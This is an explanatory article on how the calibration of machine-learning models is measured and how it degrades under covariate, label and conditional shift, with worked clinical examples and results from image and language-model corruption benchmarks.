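# How the calibration of machine-learning models degrades under distribution shift, seasonal change and missing data

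## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the predicted events occur. For example, if a model that forecasts rain is calibrated, it rains on about 20% of the days to which the model gives a 20% chance. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well a model ranks cases that have the event above cases that do not. A model can have either property without the other.

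Calibration depends on both the model and the population it is applied to. An unchanged model may be calibrated on last year's patients but badly miscalibrated on this year's, or on patients at another hospital. Any such difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to is called distribution shift.

### The definition

Write X for a case's inputs, Y for its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and f(X) for the model's probability. A yes/no model is perfectly calibrated when

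P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every probability p that the model gives.

A model can meet this requirement completely without distinguishing one case from another, by assigning everyone the base rate (the share of the population that has the event).

For a classifier with many classes, the usual definition covers only the class that the model ranks first. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) writes it as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the model's confidence in its prediction. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration requires the probability for each class to be right, and canonical calibration requires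 the whole vector of probabilities to be right at once. The paper also points out that each kind of calibration error is defined for a particular data distribution, so the error may grow on a different one.

In clinical statistics, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration in *Calibration*. Mean calibration requires the average prediction to match the event rate, and weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too mild. The formula above defines the third level, moderate calibration. Strong calibration requires the right probability for every combination of inputs, which they regard as utopian. The difference between moderate and strong calibration matters a good deal under shift. Suppose a model predicts 20% for a group in which half the people have a true risk of 10% and the other half 30%. The prediction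 is correct for the group only as long as the two halves stay equal in size.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 to five cases, two of which have the event, and 0.8 to five others, three of which have it.

| Predicted probability | Cases | Events | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

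A reliability diagram, called a calibration plot in clinical papers, shows the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the left point is above the diagonal and the right point is below it, which is typical of a model whose predictions are too extreme.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between average prediction and observed frequency in each, and averages the gaps with weights equal to the bins' shares of the cases:

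ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

For the ten cases, this is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. For the top class of a multiclass model, accuracy within the bin replaces the event frequency.

Real models rarely give just two distinct values, so their predictions have to be grouped into bins, and the choice of bins changes the ECE. With all ten cases in a single bin, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that opposite errors within a bin can conceal each other, which is what happens here. Giving each case its own bin raises the ECE to 0.44, but that is mostly noise from comparing a probability with a single yes or no.

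Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out this trade-off for models of continuous outcomes, where a related binned measure applies. Binning can only lower the apparent error there, but too many bins spread the sample so thin that a test loses power. In his example, the miscalibration oscillates 50 times across the probability scale, with a true error of 0.127. With 5,000 test cases, an analyst can use at most 303 bins if the false-alarm and miss rates are to sum to no more than 0.1. The same trade-off applies to yes/no outcomes, although the numbers do not carry over directly.

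Small samples inflate the ECE even when the bins are sensible. If the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 in the table were exactly right, samples of ten would still show an average ECE of 0.13, because five cases often do not split in the expected proportion and the absolute value turns every deviation into a positive error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) showed the same effect at a realistic scale. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model with confidence scores patterned on an image classifier, drew samples of 200 cases, and repeatedly got large errors with the standard 15 equal-width bins.

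In their tests with a squared-gap version of the measure, detecting a miscalibration of 2% required more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Bins holding equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width. Their sweep method uses equal-count bins, and as many of them as it can while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a squared-error version, the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

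The ECE is still the most common measure, including in work on language models. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes this and uses the sweep method for its own measurements. If the original test set has 10,000 cases and the shifted one has 300, the ECE will probably look worse on the shifted set even when calibration has not changed. A fair comparison needs the same binning rule and similar sample sizes, or at least intervals around both numbers.

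### Intercept and slope

Because the ECE discards the sign of each gap, it cannot separate a model that overestimates everywhere from one that underestimates everywhere. The calibration intercept and slope recover that information. Both come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's own predictions, expressed as log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

- intercept a: fit logit P(Y = 1) = a + logit(p)
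- slope b: fit logit P(Y = 1) = c + b × logit(p)

The ideal values are a = 0 and b = 1. Predictions are too high on average if the intercept is negative and too low if it is positive. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too close to 0 and 1. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, give the example of a model that predicts a risk of nearly 100% for patients of whom 75% have the outcome. A slope above 1 means that predictions are not extreme enough. In the ten-case table, the intercept is 0 because the probabilities add up to five and five events occurred. The slope is ln 1.5 / ln 4, or about 0.29.

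Two clinical models were miscalibrated in different ways. ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, was developed on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. The slope was 0.93, close to ideal, but the intercept was 0.81, and 23% more cancers occurred than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that doctors in Innsbruck tested on 4,888 patients. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so its risk estimates were both too high and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than among the patients used to develop the model (31%), which on its own should have made the estimates too low.

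A model can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 while its reliability diagram bends away from the diagonal, because two numbers cannot describe a whole curve. The same paper therefore recommends a smooth calibration curve where the data allow one, and cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. Below that, it describes using the intercept and slope alone as defensible.

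### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, (p − y)², so lower is better. It mixes calibration and discrimination, and a little algebra pulls them apart. Group the cases by predicted probability, and let group k hold a share w_k of the cases, with prediction p_k and observed frequency o_k; let ō be the base rate. Then

Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

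The first term is miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' frequencies spread around the base rate. It is subtracted, so a model that separates cases well gets a lower, and therefore better, score. The last term depends only on the population. In the table, miscalibration is 0.04, resolution 0.01 and the last term 0.25, for a total of 0.28. Giving every case a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. The model does worse than this because its miscalibration outweighs the benefit of the information it carries about who will have the event.

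That last term makes Brier scores hard to compare across populations. A model that predicts the base rate for every case scores 0.25 when half the cases have the event and 0.0099 when one in a hundred does, so a model's score can improve in a population where the event is rare even if the model has become worse. Van Calster and colleagues describe a scaled version, 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the base-rate model's score, which partly corrects for this.

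### Why a correct ranking is not enough

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn case with the event gets a higher score than a randomly drawn case without it, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for the ten cases is 0.6.

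Only the order of the scores enters that calculation. Take a calibrated model and multiply the odds p / (1 − p) of every prediction by four. The new probability is 4p / (1 + 3p), which rises whenever p rises, so no two cases change places and the AUROC stays exactly where it was. The probabilities do not fare so well:

| Correct probability | After multiplying the odds by four |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
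| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

The calibration slope is still 1. The intercept has gone from 0 to −ln 4, about −1.39.

Whether this does harm depends on how people use the output. A clinic with room for 100 patients can take the 100 highest scores and needs only the ranking. A rule such as "act above 20%" needs accurate probabilities, because the threshold reflects a trade-off between the benefit of treating a case that has the event and the harm of treating one that does not. Acting is worthwhile when p × benefit exceeds (1 − p) × harm, where p is the probability of the event. A threshold of 20% therefore means accepting four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If the predicted odds are four times the true odds, the same rule selects everyone whose true probability exceeds 5.9%, and at that cutoff there are sixteen unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

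Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two models for ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110.

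A miscalibrated model can still improve decisions. Surgeons often choose more extensive surgery when ADNEX predicts a risk of at least 10%. At that threshold, the model's net benefit (the share of true positives minus the share of false positives, the latter weighted by the odds at the threshold) was 0.44, slightly better than the roughly 0.43 that extensive surgery for every woman would have scored on the same counts. ADNEX achieved this despite underestimating risk, because an error in a predicted probability affects the decision only if it moves the patient across the threshold.

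According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found that machine-learning studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

### Recalibration functions, and the kinds of shift

Recalibration adjusts a model's output probabilities with a simple function fitted on labelled data, without retraining the model. Three functions are most common. In their formulas, z is the model's raw score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability.

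- Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number T, q = σ(z / T), so that a T above 1 pulls the probabilities away from the extremes; with many classes, the softmax function replaces σ.
- Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with two numbers, q = σ(az + b), and can therefore also correct predictions that are too high or too low overall.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function g that never decreases, q = g(p), and chooses the steps to minimise the sum of (g(p) − y)² over the labelled cases.

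On the ten cases, temperature scaling with T of about 3.4, Platt scaling with a = 0.29 and b = 0, and isotonic regression all change predictions of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.6. The ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, while the AUROC stays at 0.6. The ECE of zero is optimistic because each method was fitted and checked on the same cases.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest of these functions, cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3% on a dataset of 100 classes, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Temperature scaling left accuracy unchanged, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which class scores highest. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results both with and without temperature scaling, because general overconfidence or underconfidence can hide other differences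 between models.

Guo and colleagues also stated an assumption behind nearly all such results, that the data used for fitting and testing come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail in several ways. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays the same, as when a clinic starts to see older patients but the risk at each age has not changed. Under label shift, the base rate changes while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. Popordanoska and colleagues give the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms are unchanged. Under conditional shift, also called concept drift, the probability of the outcome changes for the same inputs, for instance because a new treatment has made a finding less dangerous.

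## How each kind of shift breaks calibrated probabilities

Covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift degrade a model's calibration in different ways. A correction that is exact for one can worsen calibration under another, and it is often impossible to tell which shift has occurred from data without outcomes.

### Covariate shift

Models usually give the same score to cases whose true risks differ. Suppose a clinic's patients fall into two groups of equal size, one with a 10% risk and the other with a 50% risk, and the model predicts 30% for everyone. It is calibrated, since 30% is the average of the two risks. Then the mix changes to 20% low-risk and 80% high-risk patients, while the risk within each group stays the same. The average risk is now 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%, but the model still predicts 30%.

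How far the frequency moves depends on which patients become more common. Let r(x) be the true risk for inputs x. Let w(x) be the density ratio, meaning how common those inputs are in the new population divided by how common they were in training. In the example, w is 0.4 for low-risk patients (20% ÷ 50%) and 1.6 for high-risk ones. Among cases with score s, the event now occurs with frequency E[w·r | s] / E[w | s], where both averages run over the training cases with that score. If the model was calibrated in training, subtracting s leaves

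new frequency − s = Cov(w, r | s) / E[w | s].

The covariance is positive when the riskier cases at a given score become more common. Here it is 0.12 and the average ratio is 1, which accounts for the 12-point gap between 30% and 42%.

The model stays calibrated if this covariance is zero at every score. That happens when the model gives every case its true risk, because cases that share a score then share a risk, and changing their mix has no effect. It also happens when the mix of cases at each score stays the same. For example, a hospital's model would stay calibrated if many more high-scoring patients arrived, as long as the mix of patients at each score did not change. The effects of changes in the mix can also cancel out by chance.

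Real models fall short of strong calibration, in which every case gets its true risk, and checking them on data from the training population doesn't show where. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) gives a synthetic example with known true risks. The training inputs and the new inputs came from two different bell-shaped distributions, the risk at each point stayed the same, and a small neural network trained on the first set missed the true relationship. After isotonic regression on training-population data, the network was calibrated on that population, and 70–80% of the cases scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. In the new population, nearly 100% of the cases in that band were positive, and the recalibrated network was further from calibration than the original had been. The model was deliberately chosen to be wrong, so the example shows what can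 happen but not how large the error usually is.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift also depends on which variables the model receives as inputs. If the clinic's two groups differ in age, and age is an input, a better model could separate them, or an analyst could reweight the training cases by w before recalibrating. If nobody recorded age, patients in both groups have identical inputs, and the same change in the clinic's population appears as a higher risk for those inputs, which is conditional shift.

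### Inputs far from the training data

The density ratio w(x) is finite only where the training population has some cases. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use this ratio and so assume that it never exceeds some fixed bound. Where there were no training cases, the data don't constrain the model's probabilities to match the true risk, and those probabilities depend on how the model's formula extrapolates.

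Many neural networks approach certainty in their predictions as inputs move further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided, convex regions. Within each region, the raw score of every class is a linear function of the inputs.
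2. Take an input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The resulting ray cannot leave a convex region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray ends up in one of them and stays there.
3. In that last region, the lead of the top class over each other class grows in proportion to α. The softmax function turns an ever larger lead into a probability that approaches 1.

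The result holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical coefficients in the last region, which the paper describes as a very weak condition.

A one-input example shows why temperature scaling doesn't help. Let the model's raw score be z = x/2, and let the training inputs lie between −4 and 4. The model gives 88% at x = 4 and 99.995% at x = 20, regardless of the true frequency there. Dividing the score by a temperature of 3 lowers the second figure to 97%, but the model reaches 99.995% again at x = 60. The temperature changes how quickly confidence rises with distance, but confidence still approaches 100%.

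In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each class's score is a sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the training points, every score is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the architecture of ReLU networks and that adjusting the output cannot remove it.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and α cannot grow forever. The effect was tested in practice by scaling up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipping the pixels back to their valid range. Normally trained networks on four image datasets still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images.

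Real photographs of unfamiliar things gave less extreme results. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and was right on 91% of them. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes, its average confidence fell only to 80%, far above the 10% per class that equal probabilities would give. Training the network to give low confidence on noise images reduced its confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, but its average confidence on images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, stayed at 76%.

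### Label shift

When only the base rate changes, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. For a case with inputs x,

P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [p(x | Y=1) / p(x | Y=0)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. The second compares how typical the inputs are of cases with and without the event, and label shift leaves it alone by definition. Writing the equation once for each population and dividing one by the other gives

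new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

If the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, a score of 20% should become about 49%. The score's original odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The base-rate odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 27/7, or about 3.86. Multiplying the score's odds by this factor gives new odds of about 0.96, which is a probability of about 49%. With more than two classes, the same rule multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

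A model that gives every case its true risk stays calibrated under covariate shift but not under label shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates this with a synthetic problem in which the exact probabilities have a formula. After the base rate was raised from 50% to 80%, far more than half of the cases that the old population's formula scored between 0.4 and 0.6 had the event, whereas about half would have if the scores were still calibrated. By the prior-odds rule, a score of 50% corresponds to a frequency of 80% after this shift.

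An imperfect model, however, is easier to repair after label shift than after covariate shift. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that if the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same, so does the distribution of the model's scores for each outcome. The correction therefore needs only the score, provided the model was calibrated before the shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove the same for binned scores. Under covariate shift, the risk at a given score can change even though the risk for each input does not. In the clinic, the risk for each type of patient stayed the same, but the risk at a score of 30% rose to 42%.

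Label shift also has a recognisable effect on performance measures. The distribution of scores stays the same within cases that have the event and within cases that don't, so the AUROC stays the same apart from sampling noise. If the model was previously calibrated, its calibration slope stays at 1 and only the intercept changes, to the logarithm of the multiplier, which is 1.35 in the example above.

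The coronary model tested in Innsbruck doesn't fit this pattern. If it had been calibrated initially and only the base rate had changed, the higher share of patients with the disease would have given an intercept of about +0.56 and a slope of 1. The actual intercept was negative and the slope was well below 1, so something else must have differed as well.

The correction carries over the model's errors from before the shift and can enlarge them. With the multiplier of 3.86, a model that gives 21% where 20% is right is corrected to 50.6% instead of 49.1%, which is a small loss. A model that gives 2% where 1% is right is corrected to 7.3% instead of 3.8%. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a general bound on the calibration error after correction, and it has two parts. One is the model's original calibration error multiplied by twice the ratio of the largest to the smallest class weight (a class's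 weight is its new share divided by its old share). The other comes from errors in the weights, which analysts have to estimate whenever they don't know the new base rate.

The bigger danger is applying the correction when its assumption is false. The base rate also changes under covariate shift, and in the clinic it rose from 30% to 42%. Suppose the clinic had a better model that correctly predicted 10% for one group and 50% for the other. That model would need no correction. An analyst who noticed the higher base rate and applied the prior-odds rule would raise the predictions to 16% and 63%. The predictions would then average 53% in a population where 42% of patients have the event.

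The direction of cause and effect can help in deciding which kind of shift to assume. Garg and colleagues associate label shift with problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with problems in which the inputs cause the outcome. Many clinical models use both causes and symptoms as inputs, such as smoking history and a cough, so neither assumption holds exactly.

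### Conditional shift, and why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Under conditional shift, the risk changes for cases with the same inputs as before. Suppose half the clinic's patients still belong to each group and the lower risk is still 10%, but a new treatment has cut the higher risk from 50% to 20%. The patients' recorded inputs and the model's scores have the same distribution as they would if the higher risk were still 50%.

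A method that uses only the labelled training data and an unlabelled sample from the new population, however large, receives the same data in both futures and so returns the same probabilities. The high-risk group's true rate is 50% in one future and 20% in the other, so the method's estimate for that group is off by at least 15 points in one of them. Random steps in the method don't help, because its answers would have the same distribution in both futures. For the same reason, drift alarms that monitor only inputs or scores would respond identically whether or not the treatment had arrived. Only new outcomes or outside knowledge, such as news of the treatment, can distinguish the two futures.

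The problem remains even when the inputs visibly change. Suppose the high-risk group has grown from 50% to 80% of patients, and nobody has recorded any outcomes yet. At least three explanations fit these facts.

| Explanation | Risk, low-risk group | Risk, high-risk group | Overall event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 10% | 50% | 42% |
| Label shift | 78% | 97% | 93% |
| New mix and new treatment | 10% | 20% | 18% |

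The label-shift row follows from Bayes' rule. In the training data, the high-risk group made up 83% of the patients with the event and 36% of those without it. If these percentages stay fixed, the group can make up 80% of all patients only if 93% of patients have the event. Medical knowledge makes that rate hard to believe for a real clinic, but the unlabelled data fit it perfectly.

Garg and colleagues call the problem underspecified because several assumptions can fit the same observations and lead to different actions. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe reasoning about uncertainty in the new population as "hopeless" without information about the type of shift. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption, but never conditional shift. For example, label shift alone could not explain the high-risk group growing to 90% of patients, because it would keep the group's share between 36% and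 83%.

Conditional shift can make a model's ranking wrong as well as its probabilities. A treatment that lowers the higher-risk group's risk to 20% leaves the two groups in the right order, but one that lowers it to 5% would cause the model to rank the safer patients as riskier.

### Calibration in several populations at once

The impossibility argument assumes that all the labelled data come from one population. Labelled data from several populations, together with an assumption about what stays fixed between them, can support stronger conclusions. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, study models that are calibrated in each of several training domains, such as hospitals:

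P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, domain e) = p, for every domain e and every p that the model gives there.

Calibration on the pooled data is a much weaker condition than calibration at each hospital. Suppose that among patients with a score of 90%, 85% have the disease at one hospital and 95% at another. If the two hospitals contribute equally many such patients, the pooled frequency is 90%, which matches the score. Wald and colleagues take the disagreement between hospitals as a sign that the model relies on something whose link to the disease differs between them, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

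A model that is calibrated in every domain is also calibrated in any mixture of them, because the outcome frequency at each score is the same in every domain and averaging doesn't change it. This covers the clinic's problem if each of the two patient groups counts as a domain. A model can be calibrated in both groups only by giving 10% to one and 50% to the other, and it then stays calibrated when the groups make up 20% and 80% of patients.

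For domains that are not mixtures of the training domains, the paper proves a theorem about a simplified setting. Each case has stable inputs, which relate to the outcome in the same way in every domain, and unstable inputs, whose relation to the outcome varies by domain. All inputs are normally distributed given the outcome, and the base rate is the same in every domain. The model is linear before its output is converted to a probability. If such a model is calibrated in more than twice as many training domains as there are unstable inputs, it gives those inputs zero weight. It is then calibrated in every other domain of this type, including those where an unstable input's relation to the outcome is reversed.

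The idea of the proof is visible with one stable and one unstable input. Let half the patients in every hospital have the disease. An infection score read from the X-ray is, on average, one unit higher in patients with the disease, everywhere. A score for the technician's marks is one unit higher in those patients at hospital A, half a unit higher at B and half a unit lower at C. Both inputs have a variance of 1 and, given the outcome, are independent. The best model for hospital A adds the two inputs with equal weight. With normal distributions, the true log-odds rise in a straight line with the model's raw score, and the slope of that line is the distance between the average scores of the two outcome groups divided by the variance of the scores within a group:

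- at A, (1 + 1) / 2 = 1
- at B, (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75
- at C, (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25.

These are the model's calibration slopes, so it is calibrated at A, too extreme at B and far too extreme at C. A model that uses only the infection score has a slope of 1 at all three. In general, each hospital adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. If the variances differ too, a non-zero weight on the marks may happen to satisfy the equations for two hospitals. With enough hospitals, no non-zero weight satisfies all the equations, except for combinations of hospitals that have probability zero if their characteristics vary freely.

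In this setting, the risk for given inputs changes from hospital to hospital, which is a form of conditional shift. The theorem does not contradict the impossibility argument, because it assumes that some inputs are stable and that new hospitals differ in no other way. A change in the base rate alone can break the guarantee. At a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease instead of 50%, even the model that ignores the marks would have an intercept of −0.85. The number of domains needed is also a practical obstacle, since a model with 50 unstable inputs would need more than 100 labelled hospitals. A model that predicts the base rate for everyone is calibrated in all of these domains, so calibration must be combined with a requirement for accuracy. Wald and colleagues note that the proofs assume unlimited data and linear models, and regard the theory more as motivation than as a full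 justification for their methods.

Their experiments extended beyond linear models to neural networks, which they fine-tuned with a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain and tested on unseen domains. On satellite images, the accuracy of land-use labels in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, accuracy in detecting tumours rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the size of that gain is uncertain because the original network's results had a standard deviation of 14 points over four runs. In a test with coloured digits, where the link between colour and digit was reversed after training, networks with a lower average ECE in the training domains were much more accurate after the reversal (a correlation of −0.92). These results support the idea that calibration across domains discourages reliance on unstable inputs, but because they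 are all about accuracy, they are not direct evidence that the probabilities remain calibrated in a new hospital.

### Multicalibration

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, need only one labelled population, but their guarantee is limited to covariate shift. It rests on multicalibration, a technique from research on fairness that protects subgroups from miscalibrated predictions. The analyst chooses a collection C of functions c(x), each of which gives more weight to some cases and less to others. A model is multi-accurate if its average error is close to zero under each of these weightings:

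|E[c(X) · (f(X) − Y)]| ≤ α, for every c in C,

where α is a small tolerance. Multicalibration requires the same among the cases at each predicted probability. Algorithms for this usually look for a weighting under which the predictions are off, adjust them, and repeat until the collection contains no such weighting.

The link to covariate shift takes one line. Since the risk for given inputs is the same in both populations, averaging over the new population is equivalent to averaging over the training population with the density ratio as weights:

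average of f(X) − Y in the new population = E[w(X) · (f(X) − Y)] in training.

If w is one of the functions in C, the right-hand side is at most α in size, so the model's average prediction is off by at most α in a population from which the analyst has seen no data. If w is not in C but a function c in C is close to it, the error can exceed α by at most the average of |w − c|, because a single prediction can't be off by more than 1. In the clinic, predicting 30% for everyone gives an average error of −0.12 under the weights 0.4 and 1.6. A search through a collection that contained this weighting would have found the 12-point gap before the mix of patients changed.

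The paper calls this universal adaptability. The usual approach, propensity score reweighting, estimates w separately for each new population, whereas a multicalibrated model is fitted only once. According to *HappyMap* (2023), which generalises the method, the multicalibrated model's estimates are about as accurate as those from the best reweighting function in the collection, and multi-accuracy is enough for this. *Multi-CATE* (2024), which applies the idea to treatment effects, likewise describes the result as a small bias in the average outcome.

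A correct average is only mean calibration, the weakest of the four levels. For the probabilities to be right at each score, the model has to be multicalibrated. If the collection includes w, multicalibration keeps the covariance between w and the true risk close to zero at every score, which is the condition for calibration to hold under covariate shift. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) contains a similar theorem, in which multicalibration itself carries over to the new population.

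The analyst still has to guess which shifts might occur, because the guarantee covers only density ratios in or near the collection. A larger collection covers more shifts but requires more labelled data to check each weighting reliably. Multicalibration offers no protection if the risk itself changes. In the label-shift row of the table, a model that predicts 10% for one group and 50% for the other would predict an average of 42% where 93% of patients have the event, even though its predictions in the training population were correct under every weighting of the two groups. The guarantee also excludes any group with no training cases, because its density ratio is infinite.

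## Image and language models tested on changed inputs

Researchers can measure the effect of a shift by changing a model's inputs without changing the correct answers. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so if a network is calibrated, its confidence should fall as much as its accuracy. Large tests of this kind on image classifiers go back to 2019, and comparable measurements on language models are more recent.

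### Blurred photographs and scrambled advertising data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They then made 80 altered copies of each test set, using 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. They compared the unmodified networks with several methods for getting better probabilities, including these three:

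- Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on unaltered images.
- Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network, repeats the prediction many times and averages the results.
- An ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten networks that started training from different random values.

They ran the same methods on data about clicks on online ads. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE, in percent, over the altered test sets.

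| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 | 4.1 / 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 | 5.5 / 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 | 4.3 / 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 | 4.4 / 10.0 / 14.1 |

Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error on the altered images, but it helped less where that error was large. On ImageNet, it lowered the lower-quartile expected calibration error (ECE) by 46% and the upper-quartile ECE by only 21%. The ensemble lowered the upper-quartile ECE by 68%.

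The difference makes sense given how the two methods work. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects the network's overconfidence on those images. If corruption widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, the same temperature removes only part of it. An ensemble's confidence depends on whether its members agree about an image. If one network gives 95% to "cat" and another 95% to "dog", their average is about 50% for each. Networks that agree on clear photographs often disagree on badly blurred ones, so the ensemble is less confident on images it is more likely to get wrong. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no improvement at medium or high levels of corruption, which suggests that the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

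In the advertising test, by contrast, temperature scaling made calibration worse than leaving the network alone, with a median ECE of 11.3% instead of 9.7%. The dataset has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical inputs, and about a quarter of the examples are clicks. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one at a set probability, which they raised step by step. This roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time.

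On the advertising data, ensembles had the best AUROC and Brier score over most of the range, but their ECE was no better than the unmodified network's. Dropout had the lowest ECE, and its Brier score overtook the ensemble's once more than 60% of the categorical values were random. Most of the deterioration in the Brier score came from its miscalibration term, and a smaller part came from lost resolution. Ensembles therefore held up best on the images and in the overall accuracy of the probabilities, but not in calibration on the advertising data, although the paper is usually summarized as showing that they hold up best under shift.

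The paper also reports tests on inputs that belong to none of the classes a model was trained on. Every answer to such an input is wrong, so ECE is of little use, but the model's confidence should fall. In one test, models were trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, and the test data added sequences from 60 other classes. The best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences it classified with at least 90% confidence. In another test, a text classifier trained on ten discussion topics was given messages on ten others, and temperature scaling did little to lower its confidence.

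### Newer architectures

The networks in those image tests were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across a picture. In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* extended the comparison to 180 models from 16 families, including two that don't use convolutions. Vision Transformers split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, while MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. Calibration still worsened as corruption increased, but more slowly in these two families than in the others, both before and after temperature scaling.

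The study tested other explanations and found that the amount of pretraining (training on a large general dataset before the task) made little difference. For one convolutional network, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. The paper concludes that architecture is a major factor in calibration. However, these figures come from unaltered images, so they are weak evidence of whether pretraining keeps a model calibrated under shift.

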